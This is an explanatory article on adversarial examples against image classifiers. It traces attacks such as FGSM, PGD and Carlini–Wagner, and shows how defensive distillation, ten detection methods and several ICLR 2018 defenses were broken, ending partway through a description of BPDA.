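# Adversarial Examples: A Flaw in Image Classifiers Known Since 2013 and Still Not Fixed

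## What adversarial examples are and how they were found

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so slightly that a person sees nothing wrong, but a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The best-studied examples are pictures. An image classifier may label a photograph correctly and then label a near-identical copy "ostrich". Researchers demonstrated the flaw in 2013 in deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind modern image recognition. Theorists are still working on it, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from the case of two pictures that look identical to people but get different labels from the network.

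In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) recalls coining the term "adversarial example" while helping to write the 2013 paper on deep networks, where it meant an ordinary image with a tiny change. By 2018 he preferred a broader sense that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it succeeds, and he included a photograph he had taken of an apple in a mesh bag. Most work on defenses has kept to the narrow sense, largely because a small change to a known image is easy to measure.

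### Classifier, loss and gradient

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. Each pixel has three color values (red, green and blue). Image files store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small pictures in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and at the common working size of 224 by 224 pixels, each is 150,528 numbers.

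An image classifier is a function that takes such a list, x, and returns one score for each class. A final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability is the classifier's answer. The scores for a given x depend on the network's weights, the numbers (often millions of them) adjusted during training.

Training uses a loss L(x, y) to measure the network's error on an image x whose true class is y. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, write as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss rises as each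 weight increases, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

An attacker can use the same method but hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which is again a list, with one number per color value. A positive number means that raising that color value a little raises the loss, and a negative number means that lowering it a little does. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, produces the whole list in a single run, so anyone who can train a network already has most of what an attack requires.

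### What the attacker may do

Researchers define a "slight" change using a norm, which measures the size of the change δ to the image. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single color value. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the change has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031 and an ℓ2 norm of 1.74. Switching a single value from 0 to 1 gives a change of size 1 in both norms. The maximum size allowed is called the perturbation budget, ε. A limit on ℓ∞ allows a faint change to every value but no strong change to any of them, whereas a limit on ℓ2 allows the change to be concentrated in a few pixels.

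Goodfellow defends the choice of ℓ∞ with handwritten digits from MNIST, an older test set of small gray-scale images. Excluding the 1s, many of which look like 7s, the closest pair of different digits in ℓ2 was a 4 and a 9, at a distance of 2.83. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to a 4 changed the image by an ℓ2 distance of 4.8, but it was still plainly a 4. An ℓ2 limit large enough to allow this harmless noise would therefore also allow changes that turn one digit into another. In ℓ∞, the noise measures only 0.3, which is less than the 0.76 between the closest pair of different digits.

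The budget is one part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about the attacker. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history and survey of the field, divides a threat model into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The goal may be any wrong answer or a particular one; someone trying to get past a face-recognition lock needs a particular one. Knowledge ranges from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker does not and may only be able to submit images and see the answers. Goodfellow complains that papers use "black box" for very different amounts of access. Capability includes the norm and the budget. Biggio and Roli treat white-box access as the proper worst case, and a defense that works only while its design stays secret is risky to rely on.

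A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under attack, which is much harder to measure. With a budget of 8/255, each color value can take up to 17 settings (eight steps down, eight up, or no change), so a small picture with 3,072 color values has up to 17^3,072 permitted versions, far too many to test. Researchers instead run the strongest attack they have and count the images that are still labeled correctly. The result is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, since a better attack can only lower it.

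### From spam filters to photographs

The first adversarial examples were e-mails. In January 2004, at a spam conference at MIT, the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed that one learning filter could be used to find extra words that would get a message past another. Biggio and Roli date the research field to the same year, when Dalvi and colleagues studied linear spam filters, followed soon after by Lowd and Meek. A linear filter gives each word a weight and marks a message as spam if the weights of its words add up to at least a set threshold. A spammer who knows the weights can bring the sum below the threshold with a few edits, misspelling the words that count most against the message and inserting those that count most in its favor, while keeping the message readable.

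Many people hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. As late as 2013, Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files had worked on only 0.025% of the files, and they credited the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli instead attribute the low rate to the attack, which they say suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this one.

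*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which Šrndić and Laskov co-wrote, then refuted the idea. The 2017 date is that of the online copy; the conference was in September 2013. The method applies to any classifier whose score g(x) has a usable gradient. The attacker takes a malicious file, computes the gradient of its score, and steps in the direction that makes the file look more innocent. If the step goes beyond the permitted distance from the original, the attacker moves back to the edge of the permitted region. The attacker repeats this process until progress stops.

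Biggio and colleagues tried the attack on detectors that count about 100 structural keywords in a PDF. Removing keywords tends to break a file, so they let the attacker only add them. Adding five to ten was enough to get past a linear detector almost every time. An attacker who could see only the detector's outputs did nearly as well by collecting 100 files, labelling them with those outputs, training a substitute detector on the labels and attacking the substitute. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, but the researchers traced this to flat regions of the score, where the gradient is close to zero and the attack stalled. When they added a term that pulled the file towards known legitimate ones, evasion became far more successful, which showed that the networks were about as weak as the linear detectors.

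Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues were studying what deep image networks had learned, not their security, when they discovered adversarial examples in them. They reported the finding in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posted online in December 2013. According to Biggio and Roli, they were looking for the smallest change that would move an image into another class, and expected to see something meaningful, such as a new background or an object changing shape. For an image x and a chosen wrong class l, they looked for the change r with the smallest ℓ2 norm such that the network labels x + r as l and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. This problem can't be solved exactly for a neural network, so they approximated the solution with L-BFGS, a standard optimization routine. They minimized a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for class l, and adjusted the weighting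 to find a small change that still made the network choose l.

The method worked on every image the researchers tried, with changes too small for people to notice. They made AlexNet, the network that had transformed image recognition the year before, classify assorted photographs as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, or less than two steps out of 255. Random noise was far less effective. On MNIST, a network was still 51% accurate under noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, while adversarial changes about one-sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero.

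The stranger finding was transfer, meaning that an example built against one network often works on another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves with no image in common, trained two networks of different shapes on the first half and a third network on the second half, and then showed each network the examples made for the others. These are the error rates for examples built against the first network, which here goes by the name A:

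| Network tested | Smallest change that fools A | Same change enlarged to 0.1 | Random noise of size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A itself | 100% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Different layer sizes, same training half | 26.2% | 98% | 2.8% |
| Same layer sizes, other training half | 5.9% | 43% | 2.7% |

In the table, adversarial examples fool other networks only some of the time, although people sometimes describe transfer as universal. At the smallest size, an example made for A caused errors in the network trained on other data only a little more than twice as often as noise of similar strength. After the change was enlarged, it did so about sixteen times as often. An attacker who cannot see the target network can therefore compensate by making a somewhat larger change.

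Another way to compensate is to attack several substitutes at once. Goodfellow reproduces a 2016 experiment by Liu and colleagues on ImageNet classifiers, in which images were built to fool four networks and then tested on a fifth that had not been used to build them. The fifth network classified only 0% to 6% of them correctly. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore gives it little protection against adversarial examples.

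### The fast gradient sign method and the linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets of the space of images, spread so densely that there is one near almost any image. Others blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

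Their argument begins with a strictly linear model, whose score is the sum of each input times its weight, w·x. Adding a change η to the input shifts the score by w·η. If no input may change by more than ε, the attacker can shift the score most by raising each input with a positive weight by ε and lowering each input with a negative weight by ε. Each input then contributes ε times the size of its weight. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the total shift is εmn. The shift in the score therefore grows with n, while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε.

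With ε = 8/255 and m = 0.01, the output of a model with CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs shifts by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. With ImageNet's 150,528 inputs the shift is about 47, while a gap of only 5 between two class scores corresponds to odds of roughly 150 to 1. Models with more inputs tend to have smaller weights, so the shift grows less than this in practice. If each input instead moves by ε in a random direction, most of the contributions cancel, and for weights of similar size the typical shift is only about εm√n. Choosing the directions well therefore makes the shift larger by a factor of √n, whatever the value of m. That factor is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. This is why a network can classify an image correctly despite visible static and fail on a change nobody can see.

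Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that their designers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train. If the loss is close to linear around a given image, the gradient plays the role of the weights, and the best change within the budget follows at once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, so every color value moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. This method, called the fast gradient sign method, needs one gradient computation per image instead of the long optimization the 2013 approach required.

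Changing each pixel value by at most 0.007, about one step of an 8-bit color value after the network's own rescaling, was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a leading ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph. On MNIST, a limit of 0.25 made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. People could still read the digits easily after this large change because MNIST digits are practically black and white. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%, but those images had also been rescaled, so the limit is not directly comparable to the 8/255 used in later work.

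The linear account also offers an explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between models. Models that learn the same task from similar data end up with similar weights, so a change that lines up with one model's weights should line up with another's. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how networks behave along straight lines through the input space and found that an image and its adversarial version usually lie in different linear regions, with significantly more nonlinearity in the attack's direction than in a random one. This is evidence against the strict claim that the network is linear between the two images. It doesn't change the fact that the attack works or that many small changes add up, and researchers still disagree about the underlying cause.

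### Repeating the step

One large step relies on the gradient at the original image, which may be a poor guide once the image has changed. Kurakin and colleagues took many small steps and computed a new gradient for each. After every step, they reset any color value more than ε from its original to the nearest value within that limit. If a value starts at 100 on the 0-to-255 scale and ε is 8, it must stay between 92 and 108, so if a step takes it to 109, the procedure resets it to 108. Their steps were one unit long, and their rule of thumb gives ten steps when ε is 8.

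They compared the two attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The one-step method halved a strong classifier's accuracy with a budget of just 2 out of 255. Raising the budget hardly improved the attack until it passed 32, when the changes also began to make the images hard for people to recognize. The repeated version made finer changes and fooled the classifier more often at budgets below 48.

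Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the field's workhorse under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which returns the result to the nearest permitted image. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection trims each color value separately, as in the example above. The method is called "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. Biggio and Roli note with some irritation that earlier attacks on other classifiers had already used projected gradients, and the method for PDF files did use them.

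Mądry and colleagues supported PGD with experiments. For each of several images, they ran it 100,000 times from random points within the budget, and the runs ended in widely separated places with almost the same loss. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they conceded that isolated, far more damaging points might exist where gradients do not lead. The conjecture also depends on the gradient carrying useful information. An attack can stall when it doesn't, as had already happened with the flat networks of 2013.

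### The toy problem

By this time most researchers were working on a single simplified contest, which Goodfellow called a toy game. The attacker may make only small changes to a test image whose label is already known. Goodfellow explained that this makes scoring practical, because the label still applies and a computer can check the classifier's answer. With arbitrary images, a person would have to label each one, which is slow and expensive. He acknowledged that the game does not model most real attacks, since a real attacker has no reason to stay within a mathematical limit on the size of the change. He also thought the outcome depended on who moves first. A defender who sees the attacks first can train on them and usually wins. Defense had proved extremely hard when the defender must commit first and the attacker can adapt.

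In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a limit of 8/255 per pixel as their example of a simple threat model. They count robustness to norm-bounded changes among the problems still largely unsolved after a decade of work. On CIFAR-10, a robust classifier must give a 32-by-32 picture the correct one of ten labels, and give the same label to every version of the picture in which no color value has changed by more than 8/255, about 3% of its range.

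## Defensive distillation and ten detection methods, 2015–2017

In November 2015, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed a defense that seemed to come close to solving this problem. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* described a new way of training a classifier and reported that it cut one attack's success rate on MNIST from about 95% to under 0.5%. The method did not alter the network's design or slow it down in use, and it changed accuracy on unaltered images by less than 1.4 percentage points.

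### How defensive distillation works

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had introduced distillation as a way to compress networks. A large network labels the training images with probabilities, and a small network learns from those probabilities instead of from the correct answers alone. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", and from this the small network also learns that the two digits look alike. Papernot and colleagues used the same method but made both networks the same size, because their goal was robustness, not compression.

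The method depends on a number called the temperature, T. Before softmax turns the class scores Z into probabilities F, it divides every score by T:

F_i = e^(Z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(Z_j/T)

An ordinary network has T = 1. A high temperature pushes the probabilities towards equality, and a low one pushes the largest towards 1. Defensive distillation then takes four steps:

1. Train a network on the usual labels with a high temperature, such as 100.
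2. Run every training image through it at that temperature and record the probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

Papernot and colleagues expected the second network to be smoother, meaning that its output would change less when the image changed a little. They supported this with a formula showing that, if the class scores stay fixed, raising T makes every probability less sensitive to every pixel. The formula did not explain why the network would stay smoother in step 4, when T drops back to 1. Their intuition was that training had stored the lower sensitivity in the weights, but they said this needed further formal analysis.

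To test the defense they used an attack that several of them had helped to devise, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack. It uses gradients to find the pixels that most favor a chosen wrong class, pushes them to an extreme value, and repeats. They let it alter at most 112 input values, which is 14% of an MNIST image. For each network they took 100 images and tried to turn each one into all nine wrong classes, which makes 900 attempts. The attack succeeded this often:

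| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Defensive distillation also shrank the gradients. At a temperature of 100, the average gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of smoothness, but in hindsight it looks more like a warning. The network still classified ships and frogs differently, so its output had to change somewhere between the two. The tiny gradients showed only that the output was flat right around each image, not how far away it changed.

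Papernot and colleagues conceded that other attacks might do better, but they wrote that the defense "does not start an arms race". They reasoned that existing attacks were already close to optimal against any model and that an attacker who knew of the defense had no clear way to exploit it.

### Why the gradients vanished

A small example shows what went wrong. Suppose an ordinary network gives a picture the scores 4, 1 and 0 for classes A, B and C. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. An attacker who wants the network to answer B needs to know how B's probability changes with each pixel. To find this, the attacker multiplies the rate at which B's probability changes with the scores by the rate at which the scores change with the pixel. B's probability, p, rises with B's score at a rate of p(1 − p), or 0.044, which is small but large enough to use.

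Now suppose the network is trained at T = 100. To produce the same probabilities, it learns scores of 400, 100 and 0, because softmax divides them by 100 during training. Step 4 then sets T to 1, so softmax no longer divides the scores, and the probability of B falls to about 5 × 10⁻¹³¹. The smallest positive number that a computer can store in the usual 32-bit format is around 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer records both B's probability and its rate of change as 0. It records A's probability as exactly 1, so the loss for the correct class is flat too. An attacker who uses these rates of change to decide how to alter the image gets only zeros.

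The adversarial example still fools the second network. Suppose a small change to the picture moves the ordinary network's scores from 4, 1 and 0 to 2, 3 and 0, so that B wins. In the second network, every score is 100 times larger, and so is each pixel's effect on it. The same change moves the scores from 400, 100 and 0 to 200, 300 and 0, and B wins again. The classifier's answer depends only on which score is largest, and multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change their order. An attacker can divide the scores by 100 before computing the gradient.

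In real networks, the distilled network's class scores are only approximately a multiple of the ordinary network's. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, added up the absolute values of the class scores and found an average total of 5.8 for an ordinary MNIST network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. Papernot and colleagues' formula was correct for fixed scores, but training with distillation had made the scores larger.

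Carlini and Wagner published this diagnosis in July 2016, eight months after the defense. They modified the same saliency attack by dividing the scores by T, computing gradients from the resulting probabilities, and simplifying the rule for picking pixels. Against a distilled network, the modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed about 36 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels against an ordinary network. Because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, the comparison doesn't prove that distillation made networks more vulnerable, but it shows no sign of protection.

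In the same month, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defense also resisted the fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner later acknowledged that dividing the scores by T does not make that attack work, and that they could not explain why. This remains unexplained, but it doesn't help the defense much, since stronger attacks succeeded.

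### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Repairing an old attack shows that one attack can work. For Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the larger aim was a method strong enough to test any defense. They kept the weighted sum that Szegedy and colleagues had minimized to find a small change δ to an image x, but replaced the loss for the chosen wrong class t with a new function f:

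minimize ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel value between 0 and 1

The function f is a penalty for not yet having the label t:

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z(x′)_i − Z(x′)_t , −κ )

The inner part is the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score. In the example above, with scores of 4, 1 and 0 and B as the target, A leads by 3, so f is 3. When the scores become 2, 3 and 0, B leads by 1 and f is 0, its minimum when κ has its normal value of 0. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that from then on, the algorithm only tries to bring the picture closer to the original. With a larger κ, the attack continues until the target leads by that margin.

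The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, the picture hardly changes and keeps its label. If it is too large, changing the label gets too much weight, and the attack alters the picture more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner searched for a small value that still worked by repeatedly narrowing the range. To keep pixel values valid, they wrote each one as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and searched over w.

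It was important to build f on the scores Z rather than the probabilities. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f on an ordinary MNIST network with randomly chosen target classes. Three versions built on probabilities succeeded on only 44% to 74% of attempts, depending on how the attack kept pixel values legal. Both versions built on scores succeeded every time, probably because probabilities barely change near the original image and change very fast near the boundary. For one version, the gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, roughly half a million times larger, so no single c works well all the way from one to the other. The old attacks already had this weakness, and distillation made it much worse.

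The new attack succeeded on every image, on distilled and ordinary networks alike, in all three norms that Carlini and Wagner tried. Besides ℓ2 and ℓ∞ they used ℓ0, which counts the pixels changed. These are the average sizes of the changes it needed, again with random target classes:

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
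| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where distillation nearly doubled the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes needed to fool the network. But the larger ℓ∞ change, 0.023, is about 6/255, still within the 8/255 limit that later became standard, and Carlini and Wagner could not see the difference in the CIFAR-10 pictures.

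Two further experiments gave strong evidence against the defense. Papernot and colleagues had found that higher temperatures gave more protection, and Carlini and Wagner saw the same pattern when they ran the old saliency attack. With their own ℓ2 attack, temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the size of the change needed. Higher temperatures had weakened the old attack without strengthening the network. Carlini and Wagner then attacked a distilled network without using its gradients. They built examples on an ordinary network, raising κ so that the wrong class won by a wide margin, and tested them on the distilled one. At κ = 40, nearly all of them transferred. For transfer between two ordinary networks, κ = 20 was enough, so fooling the distilled network did require somewhat stronger examples.

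In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017), the defense's inventors, acknowledged that attackers could evade it both by transfer and by optimization. They attributed the second failure to "gradient masking", in which a defense destroys the gradients an attack relies on without reducing the model's errors. Researchers later described a broader family of such failures as obfuscated gradients. Papernot and McDaniel proposed a revised version that keeps T at 1 and trains the second network to put uncertain inputs into an extra "outlier" class. It correctly classified or rejected many adversarial digits, but the optimization attack still succeeded at some settings, and clean accuracy fell from 98.41% to 97.28%. They tested it only on MNIST and called the evaluation preliminary.

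### Detecting adversarial examples instead

By then many researchers had turned to a more modest goal. A network that could not classify an adversarial example correctly might still be able to detect it and reject it. This looks easier, because a detector can work without identifying what the picture shows, as long as adversarial examples differ from ordinary images in some consistent way.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven recent papers. They considered three kinds of attacker. The first does not know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. The second knows the detector completely, including its weights, and designs an attack for it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. The third knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has to train a copy on other data and hope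 that examples that fool the copy also fool the original.

The ten methods rest on four ideas. Three add a second network, or an extra output class, trained to recognize adversarial examples. Three use principal component analysis, which rewrites an image as a mixture of fixed patterns, ordered by how much of the variation among training images each one accounts for. Two apply other statistical tests. The remaining two alter the computation when the classifier is in use, by adding randomness or by blurring the picture. (Blurring, and one of the principal-component methods, really try to neutralize adversarial examples and not to flag them, but Carlini and Wagner tested them alongside the rest.)

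The table gives the results for the first two attackers. "Larger" compares the average ℓ2 change with the one needed against an unprotected network.

| Method | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it fully |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | Caught 98.5% on MNIST | Always succeeded; changes 10% larger |
| Separate detector network | 98% accurate on MNIST | Always succeeded; changes 13% larger |
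| Detector reading inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Succeeded; changes 34% larger |
| Principal components of the image | Worked on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded |
| Classifying from a few components | No separate test | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | First stage caught 62% on MNIST, with 37% false alarms | No need for a special attack |
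| Comparing whole sets of images | Found no difference | No need for a special attack |
| Kernel density | Worked on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded on MNIST; changes 86% larger |
| Dropout randomization | Caught 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success; changes 80% larger on MNIST, about 5 times as large on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring | Corrected 80% on MNIST | Succeeded; changes no larger |

Several detection methods failed against a stronger attack even when it wasn't designed to evade them. Their inventors had mostly tested them against weak attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. The detector that examines the classifier's inner layers caught 99% of the simple attacks. When an attacker unaware of the detector used the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, the detector caught 81% and raised false alarms on more than a quarter of normal images, which would make it useless in practice.

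### A second network

Gong and colleagues proposed a separate detector, which is about the simplest version of the idea. They generate adversarial examples against a classifier, mix them with normal images, and train a second network to tell the two apart. This network outputs a score D, which is positive for "adversarial" and negative for "normal". On MNIST, the detector worked very well against an attacker who did not know about it. On CIFAR-10, for which Gong and colleagues had made no claims, it wrongly flagged 40% of normal images when set to catch 70% of adversarial examples.

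An attacker who knows of the detector has to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner treated the two as one classifier with eleven classes. The first ten scores are the original classifier's. The eleventh, for "adversarial", is the largest of those ten multiplied by D + 1, where D is the detector's score. If the largest score is 12, a D of 0.5 makes the eleventh score 18, so "adversarial" wins, while a D of −0.5 makes it 6, so one of the ten normal classes wins. Any picture that the combined classifier puts in the wrong normal class has therefore fooled the original classifier and passed the detector. They ran their existing attack on the combined classifier, and it succeeded every time, with an average change of 2.31, compared with 2.05 without the detector.

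Hiding the detector's weights didn't help either. For the related extra-class method, Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker half of the training data and the defender the other half. Examples built on the attacker's own network fooled the defender's network 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than the same transfer attack needed against unprotected networks. They report identical results for the separate detector. They considered detector networks the least effective of all the ideas, which makes sense because a detector is another neural network with the same flaw as the one it protects.

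### Randomness at test time

Feinman and colleagues proposed a more promising method based on dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step so that the network doesn't rely too much on any of them. Dropout normally stops when training ends, but they left it on, ran each image through the network many times, and measured how much the answers varied. They reasoned that a normal image should get the same label whichever neurons are off, while the answers for an adversarial example should vary because it lies just across a decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs per image and flagged it if the variance exceeded a threshold.

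Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack reused the eleven-class trick, with the variance in place of the detector's score. The defense still caught 60% of the examples, and a tester who stopped there would have reported it as partly successful. Carlini and Wagner traced the attack's failure to a familiar problem. The variance is computed from probabilities rather than scores, so no single value of c works well throughout the search.

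They replaced the attack with one that accounted for the randomness. They drew several fixed dropout patterns, treated each as a separate network, and looked for one picture that all of them would mislabel in the same way. If enough of these networks give the same label, a network with a new random pattern will probably give it too, and the variance stays low. The attack succeeded 98% of the time.

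The defense did force the attacker to make larger changes to the image. On MNIST the average change rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the point at which people notice. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, which was still invisible. Carlini and Wagner think this is because the attacker no longer knows exactly which network will classify the image. Even an attacker who knows every weight has to build an example that transfers between networks, and on CIFAR-10 such an example needs a change about four times as large as one built for a single known network.

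### Which idea came off best

On CIFAR-10 it was clearly dropout randomization, the only one of the ten that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. On MNIST, kernel density did slightly better. This method, also from Feinman and colleagues, looks at the output of the network's last hidden layer and measures how close it lies to the outputs for training images with the same label. An image far from all of them looks suspicious. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner added a second penalty to their attack, which disappears once the picture looks more typical than half of the training images. The average change rose to 3.81. (They call dropout's 3.68 the largest for any of the defenses, but their own figure for kernel density is higher.)

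Kernel density was useless on CIFAR-10. In 80% of cases, the adversarial example looked more typical of its new class than the original image had looked of its own, so no threshold could separate the two by flagging less typical images as adversarial.

A detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel also showed how misleading MNIST could be. They had noticed that adversarial digits make unusually heavy use of the last principal components, the patterns that account for almost none of the variation among normal digits. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this and traced it to the edges of the pictures. MNIST digits have a black border whose pixels are almost always exactly zero, and the detector was picking up the slight gray that appears there when an attack changes every pixel. CIFAR-10 pictures have no such border, and the difference disappeared on them. Even on MNIST, an attacker could fool the classifier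 without changing the last components.

Carlini and Wagner asked designers of new defenses to try strong attacks, attack their own designs with full knowledge of how they work, report false alarms, and test on more than MNIST. They also asked for source code, because they could get it for only three of the ten methods and had to rebuild the other seven. They picked randomization as the idea that deserved more work, and thought it might succeed if someone found a way to stop adversarial examples from transferring.

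## The defenses of a 2018 conference and why their tests misled

Designers began to test their defenses more seriously, giving about half the length of their next papers to testing and often using strong, repeated attacks. In January 2018, ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, announced its accepted papers. Three days later, as Tom Simonite reported in WIRED, first-year MIT graduate student Anish Athalye put up a webpage claiming to have broken seven of the new defenses. He had worked with Carlini and Wagner.

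Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) described the attacks in full in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They counted 13 defense papers accepted by ICLR and excluded four, including two with mathematical proofs and one that claimed to stop only black-box attackers. The other nine claimed to withstand a white-box attacker. Athalye and colleagues kept to each paper's perturbation budget and let the attacker know everything except the random choices a defense makes as it classifies an image.

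Seven of the nine gave way:

| Defense | Test set | Accuracy under the inventors' own attacks | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10 | Their adaptive attack never succeeded | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Tested only with one-step attacks | 0% |
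| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Over 95% | 55% |

Athalye and colleagues count Defense-GAN as partially broken and the other six as completely broken. These figures are for each defense on its own. Several of the papers also proposed adding adversarial training (training a model on adversarial examples), and this combination can keep some accuracy.

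All seven defenses relied on what Athalye and colleagues named obfuscated gradients. These are a special case of gradient masking, the problem that had made defensive distillation fail. In this case, the defense's design makes the gradient useless to an attacker, whether or not the designer intended it.

### Shattered gradients

Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. In *Thermometer Encoding* (2018), Buckman, Roy, Goodfellow and colleagues tried to break up that linearity by replacing each color value with a row of 1s and 0s that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds the first six, 0.1 through 0.6.

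This encoding destroys the gradient. Raising the value from 0.66 to 0.69 leaves the row unchanged, so the rate of change is zero. Just above 0.7, a seventh digit flips from 0 to 1, and a jump has no rate of change. Athalye and colleagues call a gradient "shattered" when, as here, it does not exist or is wrong.

Buckman and colleagues knew that ordinary gradient attacks could not run on the encoded images, so they built an attack that worked on the rows of digits. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the encoded network was 50% accurate under this attack. When they also trained the network on examples from the attack, its accuracy under attack rose to 80%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which did not use the encoding, reached only 47% in Athalye and colleagues' tests, so 80% looked like a large advance.

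To attack it, Athalye and colleagues used a technique they called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Computing a gradient takes two passes through a network. The forward pass turns the image into scores. The backward pass starts from the loss and works back to the image, multiplying the rates of change of all the steps on the way. BPDA runs the real defense on the forward pass and puts a smooth stand-in for the troublesome step on the backward pass. For thermometer encoding with l levels, the stand-in for digit k is:

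τ̂_k(x) = min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 )

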